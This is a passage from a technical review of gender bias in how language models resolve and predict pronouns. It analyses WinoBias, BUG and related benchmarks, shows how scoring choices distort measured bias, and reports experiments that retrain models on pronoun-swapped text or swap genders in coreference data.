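People who checked a sample found 85% of the links correct. One mistake was in "A physician who respects her autonomy", where "her" refers to a patient. Another involved a captain who ordered "her crew" to abandon ship, where "her" could mean the ship. If such mistakes are more common with "her" than with "his", they would make systems look worse on feminine pronouns. SpanBERT's scores come from the checked sentences, which should avoid most of this problem.

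BUG has three masculine sentences for each feminine one, and nearly two that fit job stereotypes for each one that breaks them. Among the checked sentences, 1,337 are masculine and 383 are feminine, while 865 fit the stereotype and 420 break it. Stereotypes therefore probably contribute to SpanBERT's masculine lead. The distance between pronoun and job doesn't explain the stereotype gap, since it averaged 6.4 words in sentences that fit the stereotype and 6.3 in those that didn't.

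Levy and colleagues also published a balanced subset of 25,844 sentences, of which half are masculine and half fit the stereotype. Those totals alone don't guarantee a fair comparison. If 75% of the masculine sentences and 25% of the feminine ones fit the stereotype, both totals would still be balanced, but the masculine sentences would be easier on average. A fair test needs about 6,461 sentences for each combination of gender and stereotype fit.

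Translation results show that measured bias can depend heavily on the choice of test. Limisiewicz and colleagues tested whether ALMA-R, a translation model based on Llama 2, gave people the right grammatical gender in German. The stereotype gap was 30.5 points and the masculine lead was 3.7 points on sentences from WinoBias and Winogender, but on BUG the gap was 7.8 points and the lead was 32.5 points.

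The scoring could explain much of that reversal. The researchers compared F1 on masculine and feminine forms, and F1 is lower for the rarer form even when accuracy is equal. Suppose a system translates 76% of each gender correctly on a test with 750 men and 250 women. It wrongly makes 180 of the men feminine, so only 190 of its 370 feminine forms are right. Its F1 is 61.3 for feminine forms and 82.6 for masculine ones, a gap of 21 points. On BUG, Levy and colleagues found a 24.9-point masculine lead in a German translation system with an overall score of 75.7%, and most of that lead could have come from the 3:1 ratio of men to women. SpanBERT's result should not have this problem, because the researchers measured the share of pronouns it linked correctly.

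### Skew and stereotype scores

For pronoun prediction, de Vassimon Manela and colleagues turned the same four-way comparison into two scores. They hid the pronouns in the Type 2 sentences of WinoBias and recorded whether each model gave "he" or "she" the higher probability. They then scored the choices twice, first as if the pro-stereotypical pronoun were correct and then as if the anti-stereotypical one were. Each scoring produces an F1 for "he" and an F1 for "she":

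skew = ½ × (|he_pro − she_pro| + |he_anti − she_anti|)

stereotype = ½ × (|he_pro − he_anti| + |she_pro − she_anti|)

BERT's F1 scores for "he" were 69.3 on pro-stereotypical sentences and 58.0 on anti-stereotypical ones. Its scores for "she" were 31.4 and 8.2, respectively. Its skew is therefore ½ × (37.9 + 49.8), or 43.8, and its stereotype score is ½ × (11.3 + 23.2), or 17.3.

A model that always chose "he" would have a stereotype score of zero and a skew of 66.7. "He" is the correct answer for half the blanks in each scoring, so the model would have 50% precision and 100% recall on "he", for an F1 of 66.7, and an F1 of 0 on "she". Changing which pronoun counts as correct would change neither F1. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, came close to this. It hardly ever chose "she", so its stereotype score was only 1.3, while its skew was 61.2.

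The formulas also ignore direction. RoBERTa, a retrained and improved version of BERT, had a skew of 9.2, but it leaned toward "she".

### Is there a trade-off?

Among the six unmodified models that de Vassimon Manela and colleagues compared, those with more skew generally had lower stereotype scores. The researchers suggested there might be a trade-off between the two.

The F1 scores also give an estimate of how often each model chose "he". If a model chooses "he" for a share *m* of the people in male-dominated jobs and a share *f* of those in female-dominated jobs, its F1 on "he" should be 2*m* / (1 + *m* + *f*) in the pro-stereotypical scoring and 2*f* / (1 + *m* + *f*) in the anti-stereotypical one. BERT's scores fit an *m* of about 95% and an *f* of about 80%. The last two columns give these estimates for all six models.

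| Model | Skew | Stereotype | "He" for male-dominated jobs | "He" for female-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 9.2 (toward "she") | 32.8 | 57% | 25% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 23.5 | 31.4 | 87% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-large | 24.0 | 26.4 | 84% | 66% |
| BERT | 43.8 | 17.3 | 95% | 80% |
| BERT-large | 45.6 | 21.6 | 98% | 80% |
| DistilBERT | 61.2 | 1.3 | 97% | 98% |

Six models are weak evidence for a trade-off, especially when three are versions of BERT and two are versions of RoBERTa. A simpler explanation is that a model that nearly always chooses "he" has little room to treat jobs differently. BERT chose "he" about 88% of the time overall, so its two shares could differ by at most 25 points, and they differed by 15. RoBERTa chose "he" about 41% of the time, so its shares could differ by up to 82 points, and they differed by 32.

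Odds are less affected by this ceiling. In BERT, the odds of "he" were 95 to 5 for male-dominated jobs and 80 to 20 for female-dominated ones. The type of job therefore changed the odds almost fivefold in BERT, compared with fourfold in RoBERTa. By this measure, stereotypes influenced BERT slightly more than RoBERTa, although RoBERTa's stereotype score is nearly twice as high. The apparent trade-off may result mostly from how the scores are calculated.

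### A regression for stereotype and male skew

Another way to separate the two is to estimate a model's preference for a job with no stereotype at all. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) does this with a regression, which Limisiewicz and colleagues later applied to the three Llama models:

P(he) − P(she) = *a* × stereotype rating + *c* × factual gender rating + *b*

The probabilities come from prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because". Human ratings run from −1 for female to 1 for male. "Lifeguard" has a factual rating of 0, because the word can apply to anyone, and a stereotype rating of 0.6. The constant *b* is the model's preference for "he" when both ratings are zero, so it measures male skew.

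For Llama 2 7B, *a* was 0.234 and *b* was 0.090. "Lifeguard" has a rating of 0.6, so the predicted lead for "he" is 0.234 × 0.6 + 0.090, or about 23 percentage points. The stereotype accounts for 14 of these points and general male skew for 9. For a job rated −0.6, the skew partly offsets the stereotype, and the predicted lead for "she" is only 5 points. "She" leads only for jobs rated below about −0.38.

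The other two models had similar male skews, 9.7 points for Llama 2 13B and 8.2 for Llama 3 8B. Llama 2 13B had the largest skew of the three but the smallest accuracy gap on WinoBias, at 0.3 points. This supports the argument that a preference for "he" in prediction doesn't necessarily make a model worse at interpreting "she".

The constant can include job stereotypes that the ratings miss. If people rate a job as neutral but most of the workers mentioned in the training text are men, the regression would count the model's learned association with that job as general male skew. This could easily happen, since few occupations in text such as Dolma appear more often with feminine words than with masculine ones.

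### Removing the job titles

De Vassimon Manela and colleagues tried to take the stereotypes out of the sentences by replacing the jobs with the names Alice and Bob and, separately, with the word "person".

When the sentences used names, the bias toward "he" mostly disappeared, and in the harder Type 1 sentences it often reversed. DistilBERT, which had predicted "he" for nearly every worker, had an F1 of 66.4 on "she" and 41.2 on "he", consistent with predicting "she" too often. RoBERTa scored 72.2 on "she" and 64.2 on "he", and BERT scored 62.4 and 58.8.

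The researchers concluded that job titles in particular push models toward "he". But they used a single pair of names, so other explanations are possible. "Alice" and "Bob" may differ in how often they appear in the training text and in how strongly they signal gender. Hossain and colleagues found in their tests that a woman's name was the stronger signal, which could explain the lean toward "she" here. A better control would use many names, matched for frequency.

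The results for "person" also suggest that job titles aren't the main cause. BERT chose a feminine pronoun for only 12% to 16% of the people described this way. It had chosen "she" for about one in eight people with job titles, so removing the titles made little difference. BERT seems to have treated an unnamed person as male by default, with or without a job title.

The rest of the sentence can still suggest a gender. In "The clerk works harder than the guard and gets more appreciation than her", the wording implies that the guard is less competent. Four of the researchers labeled the people in the test as competent, incompetent or neither, with only moderate agreement. Unmodified BERT chose feminine pronouns for 16% of both competent and incompetent people. A version fine-tuned on gender-swapped text chose them for 28% of incompetent people and 14% of competent ones.

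Even with a neutral word such as "person", a model's male skew depends on how the prompt is worded and how the skew is measured. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* used sentences such as "There is a person with long hair" and found that rewording the prompt changed the preferred pronoun in roughly half the cases. Forcing the models to pick one pronoun exaggerated these changes compared with measuring each pronoun's probability.

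### Sentences without gendered words

A stricter approach is to remove every word that the training text associates with one gender. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, developed a method for this called UnStereoEval. They counted how often each word in the Pile appears within a few words of "he" and of "she", and gave it the score

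δ(w) = log [P(w | she) / P(w | he)]

A score of zero means a word is as likely to appear near any given "she" as near any given "he". "Livable" leans slightly feminine and "motivational" slightly masculine. The researchers had ChatGPT write sentences around 500 nearly neutral words, made a "he" and a "she" version of each sentence, and removed any sentence containing a word that scored too far from zero. They also applied the filter to WinoBias and Winogender.

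Belem and colleagues expected an unbiased model to show no preference between the two versions of such sentences. They counted a model as neutral on a sentence if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The 28 models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the shortest sentences.

However, the filter does not correct for "he" being more common overall. The Pile contains 2.4 times as many instances of "he" as of "she", and the score compares how often a word appears per instance of each pronoun. A word with a score of zero therefore still appears near "he" 2.4 times as often as near "she". A model that reproduced the Pile faithfully would favor "he" by 2.4 to one in these sentences and would fail the neutrality test almost every time. Low results on that test alone therefore don't show that models favor "he" more than their training data does.

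The direction of the preferences is more surprising. For the strictest filter, the table gives the percentage of sentences in which a model favored "she" minus the percentage in which it favored "he". A negative number means the model favored "he" more often.

| Model | Up to 5 words | Up to 20 words | Filtered WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | −61 | −30 | −60 |
| Pythia 1.4B, trained without duplicate documents | +59 | +43 | −78 |
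| Pythia 2.8B | +54 | +51 | −51 |
| OPT 6.7B | −51 | −3 | −62 |
| Llama 2 70B | −27 | +7 | −65 |
| OLMo 7B | +48 | +47 | −72 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −52 | −3 | −63 |

On the new sentences, some models leaned strongly toward "she". The Pythia models were all trained on the Pile, yet the 1.4-billion-parameter model leaned toward "he" and the 2.8-billion-parameter model toward "she". Removing duplicate documents from the training text reversed the smaller model's preference. The base rate of pronouns in the training text can't explain these reversals unless the duplicates contained a huge share of the masculine pronouns.

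Many of the shortest sentences begin with the pronoun, as in "She hung up the telephone." The model has no earlier text to use, so the result may depend mainly on which word it expects at the start of a text. That could vary between models for reasons unrelated to gender. On longer sentences, OPT, Llama 2 and Mixtral moved close to balance, which fits this explanation, but the models that favored "she" changed little.

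On the filtered WinoBias sentences, all 28 models leaned toward "he", by 41 to 94 points. Removing words with strong gender associations increased this lean for most models, including Llama 2 70B, where it rose from 56 points to 65. The lean therefore doesn't depend on a few strongly masculine jobs. It was consistent across sentences that mentioned workers, but not across short sentences that didn't refer to anyone in particular.

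The filter checks words one at a time, so it can miss phrases that suggest a gender only in combination. For example, "works", "harder" and "than" could each pass the filter, although together they describe someone's competence.

### Neutral words for people

*Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (Bartl, Murphy and Leavy, 2025) compares neutral words for people with gendered versions of the same words. In the plural version, the first sentence mentions "the sportsmen", "the sportswomen" or "the athletes", and the second refers to some of "the men", "the women" or "the people". In the singular version, the second sentence uses "he", "she" or "they". The researchers tested six English models with more than 30 sets of nouns.

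After a gendered noun, the word of the same gender was usually the most likely. After a neutral plural noun, Qwen2.5-32B gave "men" about three times the probability of "women". After a neutral singular noun, "he" was the most likely, followed by "she" and then "they", which was 12% as likely as "he". The low probability of "they" may be partly due to its rarity as a singular pronoun, but that doesn't explain why "he" was more likely than "she".

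The researchers chose neutral nouns that can replace both a masculine and a feminine term, such as "fencer" for "swordsman" and "swordswoman". Many of these nouns describe roles that men have traditionally held, so part of the lead for "men" could still come from stereotypes about those roles.

The preference also had little effect on what the English models wrote freely. When they continued the second sentence and referred back to the same people, they nearly always kept the gender used in the first sentence, and they mostly used neutral words after neutral nouns. A model can assign "men" a higher probability than "women" and still write "people" or repeat "the athletes".

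A German model showed a much stronger preference for men. It gave "Männer" ("men") a higher probability than "Frauen" ("women") even when the first sentence used an explicitly feminine noun such as "Tierärztinnen" (female vets). This preference was weaker when the model wrote its own continuations, often because it repeated the noun.

Recent models that often avoid gendering characters can still favor the masculine when they do assign a gender. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, continue 23,800 children's stories about talking animals. The models made the animal masculine in 40.6% of the stories and feminine in 2.2%. In stories written by people, the figures were 39.8% and 13.4%. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 overrepresented women in stories about workers, but it made these animals masculine more than three times as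 often as feminine.

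## Experiments that change the training text

The most direct way to test the usual explanation is to change the training text, retrain the model and compare the results. Two teams have done this with pronouns during pretraining. In both experiments, the new text changed how models connect pronouns with jobs, but neither team measured whether the models got better at interpreting "she" overall.

### Why retraining is stronger evidence

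Comparing models trained on different collections takes less work but gives much weaker evidence of cause. If a model trained on novels had a smaller accuracy gap than one trained on news, the reason might be the novels' larger share of feminine pronouns, their dialogue, or their frequent use of characters' first names.

Even small differences between training collections can change which pronoun a model prefers. In the test by Belem and colleagues, removing duplicate documents reversed one Pythia model's preference from "he" to "she", although deduplication isn't meant to affect gender.

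*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of models partly to make cleaner experiments possible. The researchers trained all the models on text in the same known order and saved 154 checkpoints of each, which are copies of the model at different points in training. Anyone can load a checkpoint, alter the text that comes next, continue training, and compare the result with the original model, which continued on the unaltered text. Any difference between the two must come from the alteration or from random variation between runs.

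### Replacing "he" with "she" late in training

Biderman and colleagues used four models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each had trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile with duplicates removed. The researchers restarted each model from the point where 21 billion tokens (7% of training) remained, and replaced the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the experiment over the last 63 billion tokens (21%).

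They then tested the models on an adapted form of WinoBias. They used only the pro-stereotypical sentences and replaced each pronoun with the job title, as in "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were." They asked the model whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian" and scored it by the share of questions on which it gave the stereotyped pronoun the higher probability. A model that always followed the stereotype would score 1, and the researchers treated 0.5 as no bias.

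The score fell in all four models, and it fell in the longer version too. The largest model went from favoring the stereotyped pronoun to favoring the other one. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests general language ability by having a model predict the last word of a passage, dropped only slightly.

The change to the training text as a whole was fairly small. In the counts by Hossain and colleagues, "she" makes up about 30% of the uses of "he" and "she" in the Pile. If the version without duplicates has the same balance, making the pronouns in the last 7% of training entirely feminine raises that share to about 35% over the whole of training, and the longer intervention raises it to about 44%. "He" was therefore still the more common pronoun overall in every run.

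By then, the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes a model, had also fallen to about a tenth of its peak. The most recent text still seems to have had far more influence than its share of the total would suggest, so counting pronouns over the whole training set can be a poor way to predict which one a model will choose.

Biderman and colleagues also used CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. After the change to the training text, the models favored the stereotyped sentence less often. The drop was greatest in the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with. However, the scores fluctuated during training, and they left open whether the models were changing or the test was unreliable.

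It isn't clear how model size affects bias. To explain the WinoBias results, the researchers suggested that larger models are less stereotyped because they can learn more complex relationships between jobs and pronouns. But to explain the CrowS-Pairs results, they suggested that larger models learn biases more strongly. These explanations predict opposite trends, though each could be true of a different test.

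### What the WinoBias score measured

This version of WinoBias is a prediction task, because the model never sees a pronoun that it has to interpret. The score also can't separate a weaker stereotype from a general shift toward "her". Let *m* be the share of questions about male-dominated jobs that a model answers with "him", and *f* the share for female-dominated jobs. With equal numbers of both:

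score = ½ + (*m* − *f*) / 2

A model that answers "her" every time has an *m* and an *f* of zero, so it scores 0.5, the supposedly unbiased result. A general shift can also lower the score without weakening the stereotype, as in this invented example:

| Invented model | "Him" for male-dominated jobs | "Him" for female-dominated jobs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 90% | 50% | 0.70 |
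| After a general shift toward "her" | 25% | 4% | 0.61 |

Before the change, the odds of "him" are nine to one for male-dominated jobs and even for female-dominated ones. The shift divides both by 27, which makes them one to three and one to 27. The type of job still changes the odds ninefold, but the score drops by 9 points.

The reversal in the largest model is harder to explain by a general shift. After such a shift, a model should still choose "him" at least as often for movers as for librarians, which would keep the score at 0.5 or above. A score below 0.5 means the model chose "him" more often for the female-dominated jobs.

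The alteration probably changed the text around male-dominated jobs more, because "she" was already rarer there. But replacing every "he" should make the two kinds of job equal, not reverse the difference between them. Chance may have contributed, because Biderman and colleagues give only one result for each altered model.

Another complication is that they replaced only the pronouns. A passage about a king or a man called David would keep the word "king" or "David" but now use "she". The models were therefore trained on text in which names and nouns were worse clues to the pronoun, not on more text about women. The weaker clues could make the models worse at working out whom "she" refers to.

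### Changing pronouns near particular jobs

In October 2025 another team published a narrower experiment on two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. This time the models read a WinoBias sentence, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," followed by a question about which person the pronoun referred to. The researchers counted the job title with the higher probability as the model's answer.

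The researchers selected pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun and that a model got right with the stereotyped pronoun but wrong with the other. They then searched the next stretch of training text for documents that mentioned the jobs in those sentences. For male-dominated jobs, they changed every masculine pronoun in those documents to a feminine one. In separate runs for female-dominated jobs, they did the reverse. They used a grammar program to handle pronouns that don't match one to one, so that "his book" became "her book" but "the book was his" became "the book was hers".

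| Model | Targeted jobs | Sentence pairs tested | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Male-dominated | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Female-dominated | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Male-dominated | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Female-dominated | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The percentages apply to the text that the researchers altered, which covered 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, both early in pretraining.

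Every pair selected in this way starts with a right answer for the stereotyped pronoun and a wrong one for the other. Some of those results are luck, so the gap would probably shrink on a second test even if nothing had changed. The researchers accounted for this by also retraining each model on the original text, which gave the gap the same chance to shrink in both versions.

They ran each version three times because even runs with the same starting point and the same text in the same order gave different results. They attributed the differences to splitting the work across many processors. The variation also makes the results from single Pythia runs less certain.

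The stereotype gap was smaller after training on the altered text than after training on the original text, for both models and for both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. The 1-billion-parameter model had the larger initial gap and the larger reduction. The results for the other model depend on only 18 pairs of sentences, so a single changed answer moves accuracy by 5.6 points.

This is direct evidence that the pronouns in documents about a job affect how a model interprets pronouns, even when the researchers change less than 1% of the tokens. It fits the explanation that women appear too rarely in certain roles. However, a document only had to mention the job to count as a match, so its pronouns could refer to someone else. The effect might also fade, since both models still had most of their pretraining ahead, whereas in the Pythia experiment no later text could undo the change.

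### Stereotypes versus overall accuracy

Neither experiment reports the accuracy gap. The Pythia test can't provide it, because the models chose pronouns instead of interpreting them. The OLMo 2 test comes closer. For a male-dominated job, the stereotype gap is accuracy on "he" minus accuracy on "she". For a female-dominated job, it is accuracy on "she" minus accuracy on "he". With equal numbers of each:

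accuracy gap = ½ × (stereotype gap for male-dominated jobs − stereotype gap for female-dominated jobs)

The invented system from the discussion of engineers and nurses had a stereotype gap of 28 points for engineers and 8 points for nurses, and therefore an accuracy gap of 10 points. If new training text cut both stereotype gaps by 8 points, to 20 and 0, the accuracy gap would still be 10 points. An intervention can therefore reduce stereotypes for both kinds of job without narrowing the accuracy gap between "he" and "she".

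The OLMo 2 results don't provide the values this formula needs. The experiments measured each change only on the jobs it targeted, and only on pairs the model had already answered in a stereotyped way. A smaller gap could also mean the model got worse at the stereotyped pronoun rather than better at the other one.

### Frequency effects with verbs

A similar experiment with verbs shows how to separate two of the suggested causes, a low base rate and a shortage of examples. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, trained versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia. They tested whether the models could choose correctly between "adds" and "add" to fill a blank after a subject such as "the section".

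The researchers picked 60 verbs, removed every sentence containing them from the training text, and put back a chosen number. In one series of models, the singular and plural forms of each verb were equally common, and each appeared anywhere from once to 10,000 times. Errors fell steadily as the verbs became more common. The models seemed to need 10 to 100 examples to learn whether a verb form was singular or plural.

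In another series of experiments, the researchers kept one form at 100 or 1,000 examples and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. As the competing form became more common, the models made more errors on the fixed form, even though they had seen it just as often. The number of examples and the ratio between the two forms therefore each affected the error rate independently.

Wei and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read grammatical information from BERT's internal values, to find the source of the errors. When a verb was rare, the classifier often couldn't tell whether a form was singular or plural, which suggests that BERT hadn't learned the form's number. When a form wasn't rare overall but was less common than its competitor, the classifier did as well as usual, so BERT had the information it needed but still picked the more common form.

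Extreme ratios can have a very large effect. Before altering the training text, the researchers tested a BERT model on grammatical but meaningless sentences. Its error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as its competitor, and 62.5% when the competitor was at least 16 times as common.

The imbalance between "he" and "she" in the Pile is much milder, at 2.4 to one. If pronouns behave like these verbs, a model trained on the Pile also has far more examples of "she" than it needs. (Working out whom a pronoun refers to is harder than learning that "adds" is singular, so it may take more than 100 examples.)

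The effect of the ratio supports the base-rate explanation of male skew. It provides little evidence about interpretation, because choosing a verb form is a prediction task.

### The same text with different results

The Ettin models make it possible to test whether training text alone determines how a model handles pronouns. They come in pairs with the same size, design and training text. One model in each pair learns to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, and the other learns to predict the next word from the words before it. If training text alone determined how they handle pronouns, both models in a pair would behave alike.

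In *Seq vs Seq*, the models that fill in blanks chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often in Winogender sentences, mostly in place of feminine ones. Model size also affected the choice. The training text can't explain these differences, but it could still explain why both types of model favored "he". To test that, researchers would have to train the same pair on text with a different balance.

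The Ettin models also took the ordinary Winogender test, in which they had to interpret the pronoun. These are the results for the two largest sizes, since most of the smaller models did little better than guessing (50%):

| Ettin model | "He" | "She" | Neutral | "He" minus "she", in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M, fills in blanks | 70.8% | 68.8% | 71.2% | 2.0 |
| 1B, fills in blanks | 66.2% | 67.1% | 71.2% | −0.9 |
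| 400M, predicts next word | 55.8% | 54.6% | 55.4% | 1.2 |
| 1B, predicts next word | 55.4% | 56.7% | 57.9% | −1.3 |

Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so none of the differences between "he" and "she" is clear. The models that predict the next word were also too close to chance to show much of a gap. But the two that fill in blanks did reasonably well, and they strongly favored "he" in prediction but were not obviously worse at interpreting "she".

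The researchers ran short of computing time, so they trained the 1-billion-parameter models on only a third as much text as the others. This makes the two sizes harder to compare, and it may be why the larger of the two fill-in-the-blank models was slightly less accurate overall.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of the usual explanation would change only how common feminine pronouns are in the training text and then measure how accurately the model interprets "he" and "she". No published experiment appears to have done this.

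The training text would need passages that make sense with either gender, such as stories about named people. Researchers could write a masculine and a feminine version of each passage, changing the names, nouns and pronouns together, as Xie and colleagues did for their test passages in Counter-GAP. They could then train separate models on text in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of these passages are feminine. The events and their order would be the same for every model.

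Passages that mention jobs would stay unchanged. Otherwise the experiment would also change how often women appear as engineers or sheriffs, so a smaller gap could come from weaker stereotypes.

This design would still mix up the number of feminine examples with their share. To separate them, researchers could borrow the method that Wei and colleagues used and vary the two independently. Suppose again that error rates fall with the square root of the number of examples, and that a system learns nothing about "she" from "he". A shortage of examples would then produce results like these:

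| Examples of "she" | Examples of "he" | Errors on "she" | Errors on "he" | Accuracy gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 10% | 5% | 5 |

The second row shows why researchers should report both accuracies as well as the gap. Removing masculine examples closes the gap without making the model better at interpreting "she". If the gap came from something other than unbalanced training data, such as the use of "her" as both object and possessive, it would stay about the same in every row.

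The annotated coreference data would also have to stay fixed. All the models could learn from one balanced set, perhaps made by gender swapping. A second round could keep the pretraining text fixed and vary the annotated data. Comparing the two rounds would show whether the pretraining text or the annotated data matters more.

The final test should use passages with two candidates of the same gender, each passage written in a masculine and a feminine version. It should use subject, object and possessive pronouns equally often, count wrong links and missing links separately, and include a pronoun prediction task. If a larger share of feminine pronouns in the training text changed which pronoun the models predicted but not how well they interpreted "she", the base rate would explain the skew toward male pronouns in prediction but not the accuracy gap.

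The test would have to be large because the average gap on Counter-GAP was only about 2 points. At 75% accuracy, comparing 1,000 unrelated passages for each pronoun gives a standard error of about 1.9 points. Researchers would need about 8,400 passages for each pronoun to make a 2-point gap three times the standard error. Matched versions of the same passages should reduce that number, but researchers would still need several training runs for each balance of training data.

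Computing time doesn't seem to be an obstacle for a small model. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model took 2,540 hours of processor time to train, so training it three times on each of five balances of the training text would take about 38,000 hours. Biderman and colleagues used 33,500 hours to train a single 6.9-billion-parameter model. The 410-million-parameter model could probably handle the task after training on annotated data, since BERT-large is even smaller and reached about 72% on Counter-GAP.

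## Attempts to reduce the gap

Researchers have tried to reduce gender bias in pronoun resolution by changing the training text, correcting word representations, rewording prompts and editing parts of a model. Most of these methods target job stereotypes, and most published results include only the stereotype gap, without separate scores for "he" and "she". The main exceptions are a system built for GAP, a system trained on BUG, and a 2025 comparison of prompting methods.

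### Gender swapping in coreference data

In 2018 Zhao and colleagues made a copy of OntoNotes with the genders reversed and trained systems on the original and the copy together.

The researchers first replaced names with neutral labels, so that "Barack Obama" became "E1 E2" throughout a document. Crowdworkers then rewrote gendered phrases for the opposite gender, and the researchers turned the most common changes into rules, such as "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father". With both changes, "John went to his house" became "E1 went to her house". Keeping the name would have paired "John" with "her" and made names a less reliable clue to pronouns, as in the Pythia pretraining experiment.

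Replacing "her" with a male pronoun requires a special rule because "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his". "The lawyer thanked her for returning her keys" should become "The lawyer thanked him for returning his keys", but a plain word list would use the same replacement twice and produce either "thanked his" or "returning him keys". Zhao and colleagues chose between "him" and "his" by part of speech.

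The researchers also corrected two resources from outside OntoNotes. The neural system used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. In these vectors, "programmer" tends to be closer to "man" than to "woman". The correction finds a direction *g*, of length one, that separates feminine words from masculine ones. It then removes that direction from the vector *w* of each neutral word:

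w_corrected = w − (w · g) g

The statistical system used a list of how often each noun occurs as masculine or feminine, and the researchers made the two counts equal for every noun.

They tested these changes separately and together. The table gives the stereotype gap on WinoBias in F1 points and the general score on OntoNotes.

| System and changes | Gap, Type 1 | Gap, Type 2 | OntoNotes F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
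| Neural, unchanged | 26.6 | 13.5 | 67.7 |
| Neural, neutral labels | 21.3 | 16.1 | 66.4 |
| Neural, neutral labels and corrected vectors | 7.9 | 0.9 | 66.5 |
| Neural, neutral labels and swapped copy | 5.9 | 2.8 | 66.2 |
| Neural, all three | 1.1 | 2.1 | 66.3 |
| Statistical, unchanged | 10.6 | 15.7 | 61.7 |
| Statistical, neutral labels | 9.1 | 13.5 | 61.3 |
| Statistical, neutral labels and balanced list | 0.2 | 3.6 | 61.2 |
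| Statistical, neutral labels and swapped copy | 7.7 | 9.6 | 61.0 |
| Statistical, all three | 1.9 | 2.5 | 61.0 |

With neutral labels already in place, adding the gender-swapped copy of OntoNotes cut the neural system's Type 1 gap by about 15 points. This is good evidence that the genders in OntoNotes contributed to that system's stereotype gap. In the statistical system, the swapped copy made little difference on Type 1 sentences, but balancing the noun list nearly closed the gap, so the main cause of the gap differed between the two systems.

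The full repair lowered the neural system's OntoNotes score by 1.4 points, nearly all of it because of the neutral labels. On Type 1 sentences, the system's F1 rose from 49.4 to 62.8 when the pronoun went against the occupational stereotype and fell from 76.0 to 63.9 when the pronoun matched it. The system stopped using occupational stereotypes to resolve pronouns, but its average score hardly changed, so it didn't get better at the task overall.

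Zhao and colleagues did not score "he" and "she" separately, although swapping is a strong test of the shortage explanation. If 20 of every 100 gendered pronouns are feminine, adding a gender-swapped copy of the data gives 100 of each. The system then has five times as many examples of "she" and a quarter more of "he". If a shortage of feminine pronouns in OntoNotes caused the accuracy gap, the gap should have almost disappeared.

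### Swapping with newer word vectors

An ordinary word vector is the same in every sentence. ELMo, a language model from 2018, produces vectors that depend on the surrounding words, so "doctor" has a different vector in a sentence with "she" than in one with "he". Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, tested how well these vectors record a person's gender. They trained a classifier to predict, from a job title's vector alone, whether the sentence used masculine or feminine pronouns for that person.

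The classifier was right for 95.1% of the men and 80.6% of the women. Its training examples included gender-swapped copies and had equal numbers of each gender, so the difference probably arose in ELMo, which was trained on the news collection with about three masculine pronouns for each feminine one. This result comes closer than most to showing that pretraining leaves a system with less information about "she". But the test had only 62 sentences for each gender, so the difference is nine sentences.

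A coreference system that used ELMo scored 5 points higher on OntoNotes than the older neural system but had a Type 1 stereotype gap of 29.6 points. Adding a gender-swapped copy of the training data and using corrected word vectors reduced the gap to 1.0 point and lowered the OntoNotes score from 72.7 to 71.0.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no retraining. For each test sentence, they made a swapped version, ran ELMo on both and averaged the two sets of vectors. The best version of this method reduced the Type 1 gap to 11.1 points and the Type 2 gap to 1.1, with an OntoNotes score of 71.1. After averaging, the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence should have identical ELMo vectors, so the remaining Type 1 gap must come from the system's other inputs and from what it learned about them in OntoNotes.

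Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, tested whether such methods also work on sentences with no gendered words, such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful." In these sentences, "they" always refers to the second person mentioned. The example fits a stereotype because nursing is associated with women and "beautiful" is used more often of women. Swapping the two jobs makes the sentence go against the stereotype.

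The coreference system again used ELMo, but this time Dawkins left the ELMo vectors unchanged and corrected only the ordinary ones. The table shows some of the combinations. A negative gap means the system did better on sentences that broke the stereotype.

| Repair | Gap on WinoBias | Gap on "they" sentences | OntoNotes F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 17.4 | 72.3 |
| Swapped copy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 72.0 |
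| Corrected vectors | 7.4 | 14.3 | 72.2 |
| Swapped copy and corrected vectors | 2.1 | 27.0 | 71.8 |
| Swapped copy and vectors trained to isolate gender | −7.0 | 2.4 | 71.4 |

The combination that left the smallest WinoBias gap made the gap on "they" sentences much larger. The system seems to have stopped connecting nurses with "she" while still connecting them with beauty. A small WinoBias gap is therefore weak evidence that a system has lost its stereotypes. None of these scores measures the modified systems' overall accuracy on "she".

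### Gender swapping and male skew in BERT

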